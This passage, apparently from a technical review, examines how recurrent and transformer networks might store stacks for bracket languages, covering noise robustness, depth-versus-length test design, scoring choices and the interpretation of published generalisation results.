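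Noise blurs the state into a probability distribution. If two strings lead to distributions that overlap almost completely, further input can't separate them, because applying the same maps and the same noise to both never makes them easier to distinguish. The network must then give both strings the same answer, whatever follows. In a bounded region, only finitely many blurred distributions can differ from one another by at least a fixed amount, so the network has finitely many useful states.

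Maass and Orponen point out that a bounded closed region can hold infinitely many separate pieces of positive width, contrary to a claim that an earlier proof by Casey (1996) relied on. For example, the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on all fit between 0 and 1. A digit-shift code relies on this, using ever smaller pieces for ever deeper stacks. Noise of a fixed width rules this out because the smallest pieces are narrower than the noise.

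For the base-4 stack, the error formula for rounding also gives the depth that survives noise. If every bracket opens before any closes, noise of up to 0.001 at each step leaves four guaranteed levels, and noise of up to 0.000001 leaves nine. Each thousandfold reduction in noise adds about five levels. The theorem is therefore compatible with a deep stack in a network with little noise, just as Korsky and Berwick's theorem is compatible with one at high precision.

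However, Maass and Orponen also prove that for every language over two letters that a finite automaton can recognise, there is a noise size below which a suitable network makes no mistakes. A stack with a fixed number of levels is a finite automaton, so a network can in principle implement one without error under small bounded noise.

Gaussian noise does more damage because it has no maximum size. *On Probabilistic Analog Automata* reports a result by Maass and Sontag that such noise limits networks to definite languages, in which the last few symbols alone decide whether a string belongs. At every step, the noise has a small chance of moving the state anywhere. Over a long enough string, this reduces even a slot stack to a suffix memory, which keeps only the recent inputs, although with weak noise this may take longer than any experiment.

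### Errors that persist and errors that disappear

Noise also builds up in a digit-shift stack on long shallow strings. Each pop exactly undoes its push, so it restores old errors along with the symbols. For example, in Moore's push and pop maps with two symbols and a contraction ratio of 1/7, the empty stack is at 1. Pushing the first symbol sends x to x/7 + 3/7, pushing the second sends x to x/7 + 6/7, and the pops reverse these steps. If the network pushes the first symbol and then wrongly pops the second, the state goes from 1 to 4/7 to −2. A correct push and pop of the first symbol then takes it to 1/7 and back to −2, so the state stays 3 away from its proper place however many correct strings follow.

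This displacement helps Moore detect illegal strings, but it is a weakness in a network that must keep working. Tabor's remedy, in a 2015 paper, relies on the fact that a pop has to undo its push only at the states that legal strings reach, so one can change the maps everywhere else.

In Tabor's network for a^n b^n, the map for b sends every state from −1 to 1 to 0. Suppose the network is reading aabb, and a disturbance after the first a moves the state from 1 to 1.15. The remaining abb takes the state to 1.575, −1.15 and −0.3, instead of ending at 0. If the next string is also aabb, the state goes to 0.85, 1.425, −0.85 and 0, which removes the error. Tabor proves that this network always recovers from a single disturbance by the end of the next complete string.

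He extends the idea to mirror languages with any number of symbol pairs. One coordinate tracks the stack height, and each pair has another that records where its symbols are. For two bracket types, the string `({})` takes the state from (0, 0, 0) to (1, −1, 0), (1.5, −0.5, −1), (−1, −1, 0) and back to (0, 0, 0). When the height coordinate falls in the flat range during the pops, the network sets all the coordinates to 0, so the next string starts from 0.

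This recovery is consistent with Maass and Orponen's theorem, because Tabor disturbs the state only once, while the theorem assumes noise at every step. The flat range clears the stack at the end of the string but doesn't repair it, so any symbols that the disturbance corrupted before then are lost. Within a string, each b still doubles any existing error. If noise of up to 0.001 hits Tabor's one-symbol network at each step, the network is sure to match only about seven a's with the right number of b's. The reset keeps errors from building up from one string to the next, so the network can process an unlimited series of shallow strings under weak noise, but a finite automaton can do that too.

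### Noise as a test

The way errors build up distinguishes a stack stored as digits from one stored in slots. For example, the string `(` followed by many closed pairs never goes deeper than two. In the base-4 stack, each closed pair adds four times the noise from its push, plus the noise from its pop. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, the accumulated error after 900 pairs is typically about 0.12, which is as large as the safety margin around the threshold. In a slot network with units near their limits, the same noise has no lasting effect because the flat parts of the activation function remove small errors at every step.

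The experimenter should therefore add the same small noise while the network processes strings of constant depth and increasing length. A gradual loss of accuracy as the strings get longer suggests a code that copies its errors forward, as a digit-shift stack does, while steady accuracy suggests units that restore their values. The noise should be bounded, because a rare large jump can damage either kind of network. The experimenter also needs a control run without noise, because a mismatch between push and pop can also make errors grow with length. The stack must not empty partway through a string, because a reset like Tabor's could then hide the drift.

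Adding noise during training, rather than afterwards, may change which mechanism the network learns. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) found that noise during training led networks to form tight clusters of states that withstood small disturbances, and that it improved their generalisation. The languages it tested need only a finite automaton, for which such clusters are the ideal solution. On a language that needs a stack, training with noise would probably favour slots, since noise would make the deepest digits unusable first. An experimenter looking for a digit-shift code should therefore train without noise and add it only afterwards.

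## Testing beyond the training depth

Fitting maps and rounding states both require access to the network's hidden units. A simpler experiment is to train a network on stacks up to some depth, test it on deeper ones, and check only its answers. Researchers have run this experiment far more often than the others, but the results are hard to interpret because deeper strings are usually longer too, and an analog stack may fail at the same depth as a stack with a fixed number of slots.

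### Separating depth from length

A network that handles long strings well can still do badly on deeply nested ones. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) reports a small transformer that got every flat string of 1,000 symbols right but always failed on a five-symbol string with two levels of brackets. After training on deeper strings, the same type of model handled seven levels, but its accuracy on strings of 100 symbols fell to about 75%.

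Random sampling does not separate length from depth. The greatest depth of a uniformly drawn balanced string averages about 7 for 50 symbols and 11 for 100, so doubling the length of the test strings also adds about four levels. Selecting strings by depth tends to change their length too, because the deeper strings in a random sample tend to be longer. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), for example, trains on strings no deeper than 4 and tests on strings that reach 8 or more.

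It's cleaner to choose both numbers in advance. *MapFormer* (2025) does this for two-bracket Dyck by fixing a length and a greatest depth, then adjusting the sampling so that each string reaches that depth and returns to zero. A simpler recipe is to open d − 1 brackets in random order, insert p closed pairs, and then close the d − 1 brackets. The string has a greatest depth of d and a length of 2(d − 1 + p), so the number of closed pairs sets the length:

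| Greatest depth | 40 symbols | 100 symbols | 400 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 pairs | 46 pairs | 196 pairs |
| 10 | 11 pairs | 41 pairs | 191 pairs |
| 20 | 1 pair | 31 pairs | 181 pairs |

If training covered lengths up to 100 and depths up to 10, the middle column tests depth alone and the middle row tests length alone. Within a column, the first bracket is always the same distance from its partner, which is the last symbol of the string. The test set should also include strings of more varied shapes, since a network may fail on 41 closed pairs in a row simply because its training data contained no such string.

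### Scoring only the closing brackets

An opening bracket is always legal in a Dyck language without a depth limit, so a network needs no memory to predict that one may come next. Suppose the language has two bracket types, and the network must mark each of the four brackets as legal or illegal while at least one bracket is open. If it marks both opening brackets as legal and guesses which closing bracket is legal, it gets 75% of the marks right on average.

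Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, avoided this problem by scoring only closing brackets. Their LSTM read a string up to just before a closing bracket and had to predict that bracket's type. With k types, guessing is right 1/k of the time, or half the time with two types.

Even 50% is too low a baseline. In uniformly drawn strings, about half of the closing brackets come directly after their partners, so a network that remembers only the last symbol scores about 75%. A network with a separate counter for each bracket type can guess whichever type is more common on the stack, which is right about 62% of the time at depth 10. The experimenter should score deep brackets separately and also count how often the network gets a whole run of closing brackets right. A network with separate counters can close only 11 of the 1,024 possible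 ten-symbol stacks without a mistake.

The training targets matter too. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) includes versions of the task with a depth limit of 4 or 8, at which opening brackets are no longer legal. This suits a bounded language, but it trains the network to treat deeper strings as impossible. To test beyond the training depth, it's better to leave deep strings out of the training data but keep opening brackets legal at every depth.

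### Wrong strings with a deep mismatch

Some experiments test whether the network accepts correct strings and rejects wrong ones. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* uses next-symbol prediction instead because wrong strings that rule out shortcuts are hard to design. A random sequence of brackets usually breaks the rules within a few symbols, so a network can reject it without storing a deep stack.

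A harder test changes only the last closing bracket of a correct string, so that `({(())})` becomes `({(())}}`. The length and depth stay the same, and the error involves the symbol at the bottom of the stack. But the change leaves one round bracket unclosed, so a network could detect the error with a separate counter for each bracket type. Swapping the last two closing brackets of the original string gives `({(()))}`, which has the right number of each type. To reject it, a network must store the order of the two bottom symbols.

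A network may accept this string even if it stores the stack perfectly. In the base-4 code, the first wrong bracket takes the state from 7/16 to −5/4, which clipping raises to 0, and the last bracket leaves it at 0, as if the stack were empty. Without extra units like Korsky and Berwick's, the network keeps no record of the illegal pop. A network that accepts wrong strings may therefore be failing to record errors rather than failing to store the stack, whereas predicting closing brackets tests only the stack.

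Dave and colleagues measured how much the choice of wrong strings matters. They trained LSTMs and second-order networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on 41 to 500, with ten random seeds for each setting. They built three datasets with increasingly similar wrong strings. As a baseline, they also froze some networks at their random starting weights and trained only the final classifier. These are the mean accuracies for a^n b^n c^n, in percent:

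| Wrong strings | LSTM | Frozen LSTM | Second-order network | Frozen second-order network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3 | 93.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| Up to a quarter of the symbols edited | 90.2 | 78.6 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| Near misses such as a^(n−1) b^(n+1) c^n | 74.4 | 74.5 | 82.1 | 69.9 |

On the near misses, the fully trained LSTMs did no better on average than the frozen ones. A network can therefore score 93% against random strings without any learning in its recurrent part.

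For Dyck languages, Dave and colleagues report results only for the middle grade of difficulty. LSTMs with four units averaged 87.4% on two-bracket Dyck, compared with 70.1% for frozen ones. The second-order networks scored 98.4% with six bracket types but only 80.6% with one, although one type requires only counting. The six-type networks had 12 units instead of 2, which must have helped. Random edits are also easier to notice with more types, because a changed bracket is more likely to clash with a neighbour. These scores therefore can't show how deep a stack the networks stored.

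### Longer strings and deeper strings

Bhattamishra and colleagues varied length and depth more systematically. They trained LSTMs on 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols and counted a test string as correct only if the network predicted the legal next symbols at every step. In one condition, depth was unrestricted in both training and testing, and in the other it never exceeded 10. The LSTMs' accuracy on longer strings, in percent, was:

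| Bracket types | 52–100 symbols, any depth | 52–100 symbols, depth up to 10 | 102–150 symbols, depth up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.1 | 99.6 | 96.0 |
| 3 | 54.0 | 96.3 | 89.5 |
| 4 | 50.7 | 95.1 | 87.0 |

The first two columns cover the same lengths, so the large difference between them must come mostly from depth. The smaller drop between the last two may reflect depth as well as length, because longer strings have more chances to reach depths 8 to 10, even with the depth capped. Whole-string scoring also penalises length. A network that makes one mistake per thousand symbols gets 90% of 100-symbol strings right, but 86% of 150-symbol strings.

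Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained networks on depths up to 15 and tested them on depths 16 to 20, keeping all lengths between 2 and 100. Accuracy fell gradually with each level. A stack with exactly 15 slots could produce the same pattern. If it lost its bottom symbol at depth 16 and the network guessed that symbol when it was needed, then with two bracket types the network would still get half of the strings right, followed by a quarter at depth 17 and an eighth at depth 18. Averaging over several networks would smooth the decline further, and the reported scores are averages over the five best of about 56 settings.

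A small classifier could read the stack depth from the LSTM's cell without error, but it could also do this if the cell held only a counter. Linear readouts could recover all ten stack symbols, even in strings up to three times as long as those in training. However, the researchers trained these readouts together with the network, which rewarded the network for keeping every symbol readable. A network trained only on prediction might store the stack differently.

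Eight hidden units were enough for good accuracy on strings of up to 50 symbols with two bracket types. Hewitt and colleagues' compact LSTM design would fit only four stack levels into eight units, and many strings of that length need more. The network probably packed more than one level into some of its units, though not necessarily as digits.

### Leaving out depths in the middle

Sennhauser and Berwick generated a million strings of 100 symbols each, with two bracket types. For each closing bracket they scored, they measured the distance to its matching opening bracket and the greatest depth reached between the two. An LSTM with 50 hidden units had an error rate of 0.38%.

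In a test of generalisation, networks with ten hidden units were trained on only half of the distances or depths. In one version, they were trained on odd depths only, then tested on both odd and even depths. The error rate was 5.9 times as high on left-out depths as on trained ones, and 5.4 times as high on left-out distances as on trained ones. Across 100 runs with different starting weights, the best network's error on left-out distances was higher than almost all the errors on trained distances. Networks trained only on depths below 13 did much worse on deeper strings or didn't generalise at all.

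The result for even depths is stronger evidence against a single rule than the failure on deeper strings is. If the network used a single rule in which a pop doesn't quite undo its push, the error would grow steadily with depth, so accuracy at depth 6 should lie between accuracy at 5 and 7. A jump in errors at exactly the depths missing from training suggests that the network treats some depths separately. It need not treat them all separately, because if the error rate were 2% on depths seen in training, it would be only about 12% on the others, far better than guessing.

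The number of units the networks needed to keep errors below 5% grew exponentially with depth. Neither a slot code nor a digit-shift code needs that many. One would expect exponential growth from a network that gives each stack its own unit, though Sennhauser and Berwick suggest that larger networks may just be easier to train.

Sennhauser and Berwick also trained a classifier to recover the type of the fourth-to-last bracket from the hidden state of a 20-unit network. It was wrong 33% of the time if that bracket no longer mattered, but less than 1.8% of the time if it was still needed. A memory of only the most recent brackets would keep both equally well. The network had therefore learned to discard closed pairs, as a stack does, even though it generalised poorly to new depths. Sennhauser and Berwick conclude that it learned a statistical approximation rather than the rules. This is a reasonable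 reading of the even-depth result, but poor performance on deeper strings alone wouldn't support it.

### Counting that eventually fails

In one-bracket Dyck, a network only has to count open brackets, not remember their order, so any failure must come from the count. In *What Really Counts*, El-Naggar (2024) trained LSTMs, GRUs and ReLU networks with a single recurrent unit on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. The experiments first appeared in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*. Each row covers ten networks, and the ReLU networks are the ten best of 35.

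| Network | Correct strings, 52–100 symbols | Average first mistake in strings of 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | Symbol 917 |
| ReLU | 74.2% | Symbol 872 |
| GRU | 92.5% | Symbol 473 |

One ReLU network got four of the hundred longest strings entirely right, and the other networks got none. So a perfect score at twice the training length did not guarantee exact counting.

The position of the first mistake can overstate how accurately a network counts. The network predicts whether a closing bracket is legal, which depends only on whether the count is above zero. A count that should be 40 but has drifted to 37 produces no mistake until the string closes most of its open brackets. An LSTM that first fails at symbol 917 may have been miscounting for hundreds of symbols before that.

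El-Naggar's zigzag strings expose this drift. Each has 2,000 symbols and repeats j opening brackets followed by j closing ones, with j between 10 and 1,000, so depth varies while length stays fixed. The LSTMs and GRUs did better with small j. With j = 500, the count should first return to zero at symbol 1,000, and the three types failed in different places:

- Most LSTMs failed shortly before symbol 1,000, which means that closing brackets lowered the count more than opening brackets had raised it. A first mistake at symbol 980, for instance, implies a difference of about 4%.
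- Most ReLU networks failed at symbol 1,000 itself because their count was still above zero, while some failed earlier.
- The GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began, because each one lowered a high count by a relatively large amount.

El-Naggar also started some linear networks with weights that counted exactly, then continued training them with the usual classification loss. After training on two-symbol strings, they got only 69% of 50-symbol strings right. The usual output function never quite reaches 0 or 1, so the loss never reaches zero and gradient descent keeps changing weights that were already correct. Networks with a clipped output and a squared-error loss kept the correct weights when they started with them, but didn't reliably find them from a random start. A network can therefore fail on long strings because of how it was trained, even when it can represent the exact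 rule and started with it.

### Current recurrent and state-space models

Recent work has tested newer models on longer strings more often than on deeper ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared Mamba with a transformer on strings of 120 symbols, using four seeds. It found an accuracy gap of about 15 percentage points with two, three or four bracket types, and concluded that sequence length limits generalisation more than the number of types does. However, longer strings are also deeper unless the depth is fixed, so the limit could equally be depth.

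*Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) describes a better control for length. It uses 30 bracket types and depths up to 5, trains on strings of at most 40 symbols, and tests on strings of up to 2,560. In one test, the string opens several brackets and then adds closed pairs indefinitely. After each pair, the correct answer is the type of the last bracket in the opening run, so a network that remembers only a suffix of the string would fail. But the string never closes that bracket, so the test does not check whether the network still stores the symbols underneath it.

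A newer model can also fail on long strings that require no stack. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s, takes only one bit of memory. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026), LSTMs scored 100% on parity, while Gated DeltaNet scored 53%, barely above chance. In *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026), Mamba's performance collapsed once the input was about four times as long as in training, and a larger state made no visible difference. Testing these models on deep strings therefore requires a control task, such as parity, at the same lengths. If the model fails there too, its failure on brackets isn't evidence about its stack.

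Short strings avoid the length problem but can't nest deeply. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) tests a^n b^n for every n up to 1,000 more than the largest in training, but tests two-bracket Dyck only on strings of up to ten symbols. Only 32 of the 1,344 balanced strings with exactly ten symbols reach depth 5.

### Success without an analog stack

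A network trained to depth 10 that still works at depth 20 may be using spare units. Suppose each push multiplies the state by a matrix that moves every stored symbol to an unused direction, then writes the new symbol in the direction this frees. The same matrix works at depths that never occurred in training, until the directions run out. With this slot code, a network with 50 units could get far beyond depth 20 without storing any digits. Using as few hidden units as possible makes this less likely. Training wider networks at the same precision is another check, because extra units should let a slot code reach greater depths before failing, but should not help a digit-shift code that uses a single direction.

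A network that keeps a separate counter for each bracket type can also pass if every test string puts round brackets outside curly ones, so the bracket type should be random at every depth.

### Failure with an analog stack

A digit-shift code for two symbols needs very accurate pops. In the base-4 code, a network can read the bottom symbol of every stack of depth 10 only if each pop overstretches distances by no more than about one part in a million. Each further level makes this limit four times stricter, so at depth 15 it is about one part in a billion. Training to depth 10 doesn't push a network to be more accurate than depth 10 requires, so even a genuine digit-shift code may fail at depth 11 or 12. Stacks with only one kind of symbol tolerate much larger errors, which helps explain how Bodén and Blair's networks could reach about twice their training depth.

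The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the failure depth. The experimenter should score each symbol by its place in the stack, then vary one other feature of the strings:

| Pattern of mistakes | Mechanisms that could cause it | What to vary next |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual decay that starts with the symbols pushed first | Digit-shift code with noise or mismatch; fading slots; suffix memory | The number of closed pairs above the old symbols |
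| Abrupt stop just past the training depth | Slots; memorised stacks; digit-shift code with barely enough accuracy | The symbols on top of the bottom one |
| Mistakes that increase with length at a fixed depth | Suffix memory; leaking counter; digit-shift code with noise or mismatch | The type of the closed pairs |

If a network abruptly starts failing at some depth, checking whether the errors depend on the symbols on top can help distinguish slots from digits. The base-4 stack whose pops multiply by 4.028 misreads the bottom symbol of `{(((` but correctly reads that of `{{{{`, where the state after three pops is 0.447 instead of 0.250, still below the threshold of 5/8. A stack with three full-strength slots loses the fourth symbol whatever lies on top of it.

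If mistakes increase with length, the type of closed pair can also help distinguish a mismatched stack from a suffix memory. With a single `{` on the stack, the mismatched code misreads it after 16 closed round pairs or 38 closed curly pairs. Round pairs cause the misreading sooner because a round bracket has a larger digit and so produces a larger error. In a suffix memory, both types of pair shrink the trace of the old bracket by the same factor. A trained network will have different counts, but the fitted push and pop maps predict them, and a close match between the predicted and observed counts would be good evidence for a mismatched stack.

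### Several seeds and several training depths

Networks with the same architecture and training data can learn different mechanisms. Dave and colleagues' LSTMs averaged 90.2% on a^n b^n c^n with edited wrong strings, but the standard deviation was 15 points and the best network scored 98.1%. Good performance on familiar strings doesn't show which networks generalise. In El-Naggar's experiments, validation loss explained about half of the variation in where LSTMs first failed, but less than a tenth of it for ReLU networks.

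If one network in ten learns an analog stack, an experiment with four seeds will find none about two times in three. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires 29 seeds. The experimenter should plot accuracy against depth separately for each network, because averaging ten networks that each fail abruptly at a different depth produces a curve that declines smoothly.

If a network trained to depth 10 fails at depth 12, it may have run out of precision or units, or it may have learned only as much as training required. Training new networks to depths of 5 and 20, with the same range of string lengths, separates these explanations. A limit set by precision or units would stay near 12 at every training depth. If the failure depth moves to about 6 and 21, training is setting the limit, though the network could still be using either slots or digits. If the gap between failure depth and training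 depth grows as training depth increases, that is a better sign of one rule for all depths, provided that the networks have too few units to hold the extra symbols in slots.
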